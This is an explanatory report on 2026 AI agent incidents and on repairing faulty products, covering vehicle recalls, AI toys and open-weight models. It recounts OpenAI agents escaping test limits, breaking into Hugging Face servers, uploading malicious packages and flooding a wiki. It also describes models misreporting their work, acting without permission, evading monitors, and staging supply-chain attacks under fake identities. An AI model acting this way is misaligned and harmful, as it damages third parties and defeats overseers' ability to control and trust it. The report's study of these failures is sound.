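RubyGems distributes packages of code for the programming language Ruby. Researchers found that agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it in May, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. A benign purpose would not make the packages harmless. OpenAI said it was in touch with RubyGems, but did not say whether it had warned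 the service before the researchers published their findings.

Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

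In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explains that it had treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) largely as a research question and reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because the agents had harmed other companies' security. The owner of an affected wiki or package service would want to know about an incident however OpenAI classified it. The reporting laws described earlier mostly apply only to serious harm, so OpenAI had much discretion over what to report.

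OpenAI was much quicker to disclose the Hugging Face break-in once it understood what had happened. While taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, its agents searched Hugging Face for the answers. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's security team received an alert about the agents on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

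In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some in which agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. The July statement may still be accurate, but it gave little idea of how many other organisations the agents had reached. One was the Australian government, whose medical data the agents accessed, and OpenAI apparently waited weeks before telling officials (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

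### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the messages again, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

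The agents continued until 4 July, when they overloaded and crashed an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders managing the response did not know how significant the messages were, although colleagues had already spotted them twice. The break-in began four days after the tests resumed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the longer technical report says only that they "could have". OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It already used similar monitoring on many training runs, but not on this test.

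Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident in August. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That week includes the break-in but not the warning in May or the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. Their task therefore covered how the models behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

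### Two pauses in training

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped training and running the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, along with models derived from it. OpenAI lost no sales by doing this, because it had never planned to release that model.

The other pause affected future products. For two weeks from late July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI describes the cost and delays as "significant" but gives no figure.

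Some research then resumed under stricter rules. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June the default had been to keep going, and the run continued.

A training pause, unlike a product withdrawal, can stop agents running inside the developer, but the first pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The direct harm was probably small, but this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures on 18 August.

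OpenAI disclosed the escape five days later and again paused training of its most advanced models. It also stopped running its most capable models, evidently unreleased ones, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. Training would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). OpenAI could judge for itself whether it had met both conditions.

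The September escape may not have been the only one. The research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn wrote about it.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become worse in two areas, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*:

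- **Deception.** The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- **Authorisation.** It pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

It had also improved by becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the goals of persistence and respecting limits conflict. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but training a model to persist can also teach it to ignore limits.

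Something similar had happened in July. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages to each other. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before DevDay, its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But no customer depended on the model yet, and GPT-6 Astra was still available. OpenAI also plans to build later models on the same base model, the version before the final stages of training, so it did not have to write off its whole investment.

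### GPT-5.6 Sol stays on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the Hugging Face break-in than the research model did. One agent running on it repeated an attack developed by other agents and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from sale.

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents in the test ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a later experiment based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason to treat the test and commercial versions differently, though OpenAI designed and ran the experiment itself.

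GPT-5.6 Sol also overstepped in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. In July 2026 the institute gave several models a hacking challenge and access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which the institute also considers a possible cause.

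### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated attacks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale of hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's reasons for considering the release safe. GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors the model whenever a customer has it use tools. However, the overview also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors check, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers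 told it to.

OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model oversteps when a task is hard or impossible. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

The British institute found nearly the opposite. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test it gave the model before the public release, with the cyber classifiers off. Other language models simulated everything the agent dealt with, so it could not harm a real system. The institute wanted to know whether the model would go outside its assignment and carry out a supply-chain attack on open-source projects, hiding malicious code in software that other people then install.

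GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so in a smaller set of tests. Constantin (2026) summarises these figures from the institute's full report in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Typically, GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code for a project and submitted it under a false identity. Sometimes it first made harmless contributions, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger.

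The model often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the reply.

In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the institute told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A business using the model could therefore reduce the risk by setting precise limits, but could not rely on them completely.

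The main weakness of the experiment is that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to recognise the simulation, so it might behave differently if it believed the targets were real. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the results concerning, noting that the model was uncertain in its reasoning and also attacked targets it had described as real.

The two tests' results can both be accurate, because the tests cover different situations. OpenAI had already begun using lessons from the Hugging Face incident to train its next models, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of overstepping without becoming more careful in general. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its alignment tests relate to the model's training. The revised card warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings.

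### Doubts about the release, and a successor

The institute published its findings on 28 September, when GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 25 days. Jackson cited them as evidence that models already on the market also carried risk. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra available and gave it a larger role. On 29 September it added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

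OpenAI's best argument for this decision is the safeguards it described at launch. Customers use GPT-6 Astra with classifiers and monitoring, so the 29.2 percent figure does not measure how often the commercial version would attack anyone. But it shows that the safeguards have more to stop than OpenAI's own test suggested. The model is also harder to monitor than its predecessor.

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed the next version by only weeks. On 1 December UK AISI reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The institute had again switched off the safeguards. The test measures hacking skill, so customers cannot use it to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than the cancelled model or more willing to ask permission.

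### Should OpenAI decide alone?

OpenAI's decisions can be read as proof that a developer can restrain itself. Nobody ordered the company to pause training or cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and it accepted delays and unhappy customers. Jackson credits the company for this and doubts that it cancelled the model for publicity, since investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models.

However, it was relatively easy for OpenAI to restrain itself with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that misleads its users and acts without their permission mainly hurts paying customers, who can leave. The German wiki, RubyGems and the Australian government were not harmed as customers, so they could not put pressure on OpenAI by leaving. OpenAI was less careful with them. It let tests continue after warnings and often disclosed incidents late or only after outsiders had found them.

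OpenAI also seems to have compared each model with earlier ones instead of applying a fixed limit. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor, and defended GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can prevent a decline in safety, but they allow the release of a dangerous model if the previous one was just as dangerous. The result also depends on the test used, and by the British institute's measure, GPT-6 Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

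Jackson concludes that governments should assess models and decide which are safe enough to release, rather than leaving that decision to private companies. OpenAI's rivals may be less cautious, and each has a financial reason to release its model while a competitor waits. The European Commission can already restrict a model, but in autumn 2026 it was still gathering information about the incidents.

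Developers would still need to run their own tests if releases required government approval. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use the model, and a regulator without early access would not have known about them. Regulators would also have to test models that can recognise a simulation. Government approval would help most when a developer wants to release a model despite evidence against doing so. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no power to delay it. If the release had required approval, a regulator could have made OpenAI respond to the findings before selling the model.

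## Repairing by software update, and checking the repair

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody was using it yet. When a fault appears in a product already in use, the company often leaves the product in service and updates its software. An update usually costs much less than a withdrawal and can reach every copy within days. But the update may not remove the danger, and the company that wrote it has an interest in assuming that it does. Some of the best evidence on whether updates work comes from vehicles, because US manufacturers must report what they have repaired and the regulator can reopen the case.

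### How a US vehicle recall works

A recall starts when the manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concludes that a vehicle has a safety defect. NHTSA's investigators look for patterns in owners' complaints and manufacturers' crash reports. If they find one, they open a preliminary evaluation, which they can upgrade to a more thorough engineering analysis. If they conclude that the vehicle has a defect, they usually ask the manufacturer to recall it.

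Once a manufacturer decides there is a defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. The notice covers the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must also write to the owners within 60 days, even if the update has already installed automatically.

The remedy is free for the owner. The manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, and for software defects it nearly always chooses a repair. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance. The manufacturer reports every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired.

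If crashes or complaints continue, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to examine whether the remedy works and whether the recall covered enough vehicles. It can demand data, test repaired vehicles and, after a hearing, order the manufacturer to do more. NHTSA also opens recall queries over ordinary software faults. In October 2026 it opened one into Ford's Maverick pickup after five owners complained that the rear-view camera still froze after a software repair.

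### Tesla's recalls of Full Self-Driving and Autopilot

Tesla sells two driver assistance systems that can steer, accelerate and brake but require constant supervision. Autopilot combines cruise control with lane-keeping. Full Self-Driving also handles junctions and city streets.

In February 2023, at NHTSA's request, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that had a test version of Full Self-Driving. The software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without stopping completely, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution, or react too little to a change in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but promised an update to correct the behaviour, and stopped giving the test version to new users until the update was ready.

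Tesla had already recalled 53,822 cars a year earlier because it had programmed the system to roll slowly through some stop signs. It removed that feature, but incomplete stops were again among the faults in 2023. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 reports. These reports concern the same general problem of cars breaking traffic rules, but they do not prove that the 2023 repair failed, since Tesla had replaced much of the software by then.

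The Autopilot recall of December 2023 was much larger, at 2,031,220 cars, and concerned a different kind of defect. Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla again disagreed with the agency but agreed to add warnings, as Electrek (2024) reported. The update had five parts:

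- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, so that a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control and notices the car slowing down;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week ban from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
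- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

### Why NHTSA doubted the Autopilot repair

NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla's notice. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of grip or control, and five happened after the driver accidentally overrode the steering while the cruise control stayed on.

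The single-pull option was supposed to prevent crashes of that last type, but it was off by default in the recalled cars. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered, before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Meanwhile, Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring, so NHTSA was examining a slightly different repair from the one Tesla first installed.

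Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them. An update outside a recall requires no letter to owners and no completion reports, so the repair is harder for anyone else to check.

Twenty crashes are not enough to judge whether the repair reduced the danger, because the number depends on how far the cars drove. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the repair would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on human drivers. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to answer. There is no known decision on the remedy, more than two and a half years after the query began.

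By the end of 2025, Tesla had repaired 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit reach as large a share of their vehicles. But the figure counts installations and doesn't show whether the update prevented crashes.

NHTSA has closed investigations after remote repairs. In June 2026 it ended an investigation into failing power steering after Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars and corrected the fault with an update (Quartz, 2026). It also closed its investigation of Smart Summon, which lets a Tesla drive across a car park to its owner, after six software updates. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that the agency said closing the case did not rule out a defect.

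### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its own fleet, so it does not have to persuade private owners to accept an update. It can often finish a repair before it files the recall. The table lists its main software recalls for driving faults.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudging the path of a towed pickup truck |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a utility pole |
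| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses |
| First half of 2026 | Thousands | Driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals |

Waymo's school bus repair is the clearest sign so far that a completed update may not be enough. Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified had occurred after the installation. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

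The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the fault, but the update may have made the fault rarer. Waymo's fleet was growing, and people may have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, and how often they passed it, before and after the update.

The freeway fault also returned in some form after Waymo issued a recall over incidents at closed ramps (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 11 November 2026 California's DMV, which had suspended Cruise three years earlier, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV found that three cars had separately driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic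 (The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only to California. It was the second such halt in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars could still use ordinary streets. About a week later, Waymo filed the two November recalls, which cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had reportedly already installed an update for the hand signals, but had no final repair for the closed lanes. According to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), the cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times.

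### When a product is safer on average

Waymo's cars nevertheless have a good overall safety record. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

This is a strong argument against suspending the whole service. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, an 82 percent reduction would leave Waymo with 0.72. A suspension that moved 10 million miles to human drivers would then cause about 33 additional injury crashes. To justify the suspension, a regulator would have to expect the fault to do more harm than that in the same period.

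A freeway ban affects far fewer miles, and the 82 percent figure is weak evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles in its analysis come from slower roads. Its cars could be much safer than human drivers in cities but more dangerous than them near freeway construction.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but 11 entries into closed lanes are too few to show that the risk is low. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be a 31 percent chance of no collisions in 11 entries (0.9 to the power of 11). A collision at freeway speed could also kill several road workers.

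Averages also do not show who is at risk. Having fewer crashes overall benefits passengers and most other road users, but the closed-lane fault endangers road workers and the school bus fault endangers children. Few of these people chose to use a robotaxi. Under US recall law, NHTSA considers whether the defect itself poses an unreasonable risk, and a manufacturer cannot offset a defect against its good record elsewhere.

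A good average safety record is therefore a reason to choose a narrow restriction, but not to ignore the fault. California's order fits this approach because it barred Waymo only from the roads where the fault occurred and let it keep its city service. A similar restriction could work for school buses. In 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while buses were picking up and dropping off children. A narrow restriction is possible only if the company or regulator can predict where the fault will occur. Cruise's failure to detect a person under the car could have happened on any street, which made a wider suspension easier to defend.

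### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices can reach the market with little testing on patients, and some are later recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) covers 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. It reports 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

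About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (evidence from patients or their data that the device works as intended). The FDA authorises most AI devices because they are similar enough to a device already on the market, and this route often requires no clinical trial.

The study cannot show that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls, and their products may have more users who could notice a fault. An early recall can also mean that a company was watching its product closely. Still, testing on patients could plausibly catch measurement errors before release, and the timing of the recalls suggests that early users often found them instead.

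The recalled devices were recalled three times each on average. Some of these recalls may have concerned separate faults or different versions, so the average does not measure how often repairs failed.

### Evidence that a repair worked

The first test of a repair is to repeat the situation in which the product failed. The tester should also run the old version, because if the old version passes, the test has not reproduced the fault. NHTSA compared Teslas before and after the Autopilot update in this way. A chatbot's answers vary, so a single repetition is not enough. If a fault appears in one answer out of 100, an unrepaired model has a 37 percent chance of not showing it in 100 attempts. About 300 attempts are needed to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

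A repair can pass this test and still be too narrow. A car that has learned to respect one closed ramp may not recognise a lane closed by cones or a police officer waving traffic away. Similarly, the 99 percent success rate of Fable 5's new classifier covers only one jailbreak technique. Testers therefore need to vary details that should not matter, such as the weather, the position of the cones or the wording of a prompt. They should also include harmless cases, because a repair can introduce new faults, such as a car stopping for every parked bus or a model refusing ordinary programming questions.

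Data from actual use can reveal situations that the testers did not think of. The useful measure is how often the product fails in situations where the fault could occur. For a car's behaviour around school buses, that means failures per stopped bus, not per mile, because driving safely all summer while schools are closed does not test the repair. Rare faults take a long time to rule out. If a fault used to occur once per million miles, the fleet has to drive about three million miles without it before there is good evidence of improvement. A later update can also undo the repair, so the company should repeat the original tests with every new version.

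Someone other than the company should check the results. NHTSA has its own vehicle test centre, and cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars passing the buses. CAISI, the government's testing body, checked the results for Fable 5. An outside tester needs the old version, the new one and the company's usage data, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla in its letter for much more than a count of installed updates.

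A company's incentive to provide this evidence depends on whether its product is restricted in the meantime. Tesla could keep selling cars with Autopilot while NHTSA examined the repair, so a slow inquiry did it little harm. Waymo loses freeway rides in California every day until it satisfies the DMV, so it has a strong reason to prove that its repair works.

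## Products and copies the developer does not control

Tesla and Waymo control the driving software in their cars, so each can change it across its whole fleet. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has less control, as does a developer whose model other people have downloaded.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, sold by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. It sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. In 2025 it used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose a different model on a web page.

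The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys that year. One of the four could not hold an internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group questioned the other three about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, first in short conversations and then in longer ones of ten minutes to an hour.

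In the short conversations, all three toys tended to avoid the adult topics or refer the user to a grown-up. In the longer ones, Kumma discussed sexual fetishes in detail and brought up sexual topics the researchers had not mentioned. When running on GPT-4o, it also told them where to find knives, pills and matches. When running on Mistral Large, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for adults. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

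The testers were adults looking for faults, and the toys did not always give the same answer twice. The results therefore show that Kumma could respond this way, but not how often a child would have heard such answers.

PIRG published the report on 13 November 2025. FoloToy withdrew Kumma and the rest of its AI toys from sale, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that within days, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models for violating its policies. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy stresses that no regulator had required the pause. But the company had lost the supplier of its default model, so it could not have kept selling the same toy for long.

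The withdrawal was short. In a statement quoted in MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, FoloToy said on 25 November, just before the Christmas shopping season, that it had begun restoring sales after "a full week" of review and testing.

### What changed in the toy

FoloToy says it tightened its rules on what the toy may discuss and added safeguards to its cloud software, where users cannot change them. In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2026), US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked why the original safeguards had failed and how FoloToy had updated them. FoloToy had told the senators that it worked with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, and they asked whether TÜV Rheinland had tested an AI product before.

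It is also unclear which model the bear used after its return. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore reports that the choices offered to owners included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. But MustShareNews reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform from the Chinese company ByteDance. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered Landymore's questions.

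In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still cut off, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore considers whether the advertising was false, whether FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, or whether it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case the advertising would still have been wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight.

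In retests, PIRG found the bear "better behaved" in December 2025, and in November 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) contrasts the bear with Alilo's talking rabbit, which gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Alilo had also promised a "rigorous" review after the first test.

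Kumma's improvement could be due to the new filters, a new model or both. The cause matters because an owner or FoloToy might change the model again, and good results with one model do not guarantee good results with the next.

### Cut-offs by a model supplier

OpenAI acted within days of the report. Four months later, in March 2026, two senators were still urging the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026).

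A supplier can act this fast because it only has to enforce its own terms of use, without holding a hearing or proving to a court that the product is dangerous. It can also disable an account from anywhere, even if the customer is in Singapore and ships its toys from China. Virtually all toy recalls in the US are voluntary, as Murray and colleagues point out, and a foreign company has less to fear from an American agency. Unlike a suspension of sales, a cut-off also affects toys that families already own, because every answer comes from the supplier's servers.

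The decision also cost OpenAI little revenue. In the earlier inequality, *W* was the revenue from one small toymaker, while *R* was the damage from headlines linking ChatGPT's maker to a teddy bear that talked about sex. The choice would be harder for a supplier if the customer were a large company.

Low-stakes decisions of this kind may depend on press coverage. Futurism found that several other AI bears whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models were still on Amazon after the cut-off. PIRG also tested how easily a toymaker could get access to AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, while Anthropic asked whether the product was meant for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. If signing up is that easy, a banned company can probably return under a new name.

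A toymaker can also switch suppliers. A toy like Kumma sends text to a model and receives text back, so its maker may only need to change the address to which the software sends requests, the access key and some instructions. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single supplier by default. That protects its customers from an outage, but it also weakens the threat of a cut-off. OpenAI's decision did not affect access to Mistral Large, the model that had explained how to light a match. A cut-off keeps a dangerous product off the market only if the other suppliers know about it and refuse too. This would be easier if toymakers disclosed which models they use. More than 100 organisations and experts complained in January 2026 that AI toy companies were not transparent enough about this (Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026)).

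Shops can also stop selling a toy, whichever AI model it uses. After PIRG's 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed toys that the group had criticised (Belsky, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, 2026). By 3 December Amazon had taken down toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys now needed its approval in advance. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed this but said that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". A toymaker can also sell through its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma in 2025. A law can cover those direct sales within its territory, and California will soon ban sales of AI chatbot toys for four years (KQED, *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

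### Google's removal of Gemma

Before she questioned FoloToy, Senator Blackburn had complained to Google about Gemma, a family of open-weight models. In a letter of 30 October 2025, she wrote that someone had asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape. The model had invented an allegation involving a state trooper and given links that did not support it, which Blackburn called defamation.

Google responded in early November by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. It said it had built Gemma for developers and never intended it as a consumer tool for factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could download the model's files from other sites.

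Google had therefore withdrawn one way of reaching the model. This was a reasonable response to the problem as Google described it, since members of the public are more likely than programmers to mistake an invented answer for a fact. But the downloaded files had not changed, so another company could use them in a public chatbot that would produce the same kind of made-up story. Even if Google trained a better version, it could not make anyone install it.

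### What anyone can still do about copies

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can stop offering the files, warn users and publish a corrected version. It can also sue a business that breaks the licence. Gemma's terms of use at the time reserved Google's right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise". That clause may help against a company that uses the model openly, but Google cannot disable a file on an offline laptop.

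A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the model's page or block downloads. If it required users to log in before downloading, it can also warn the people who already have a copy. But other users may upload the files again. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without explanation, and users soon offered a duplicate on the same site.

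A regulator can order developers and hosting sites within its reach to stop distributing a model. It can also act against businesses that use the model, because they are easier to find than private users and have more to lose. Orders against a company or its service do not affect other copies. When the Federal Trade Commission makes a company delete a model, the order binds only that company, and Italy's order against DeepSeek's chatbot did not stop Italians from running DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own computers. The authorities can usually act against private users only by prosecuting them individually for illegal uses that have already happened.

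The smaller versions of Gemma run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which most users rent. A cloud company that refuses to run one of these large models can therefore prevent many people from using it, even if no copies are deleted.

### Deciding whether to release the weights

Because a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, it has to consider faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a serious fault that will cause $10 million of harm per month, and that any such fault will be discovered after one month. If the developer hosts the model and switches it off at that point, the expected harm is $0.5 million. If the weights are public and use of the old copies halves every six months after the discovery, the expected harm is about $4.8 million. The developer may ignore most of this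 difference, because victims will find it hard to trace the harm from a stranger's modified copy back to the original model.

There are also good arguments for releasing open weights. Outside researchers can examine them and may find the fault sooner. Customers who run their own copy are safe from a sudden shutdown like the one that cut businesses off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. And if an equally capable model is already available for download, one more release adds little danger. This last argument is convincing for a small model like Gemma, but weak for a model that can do something no earlier public model could.

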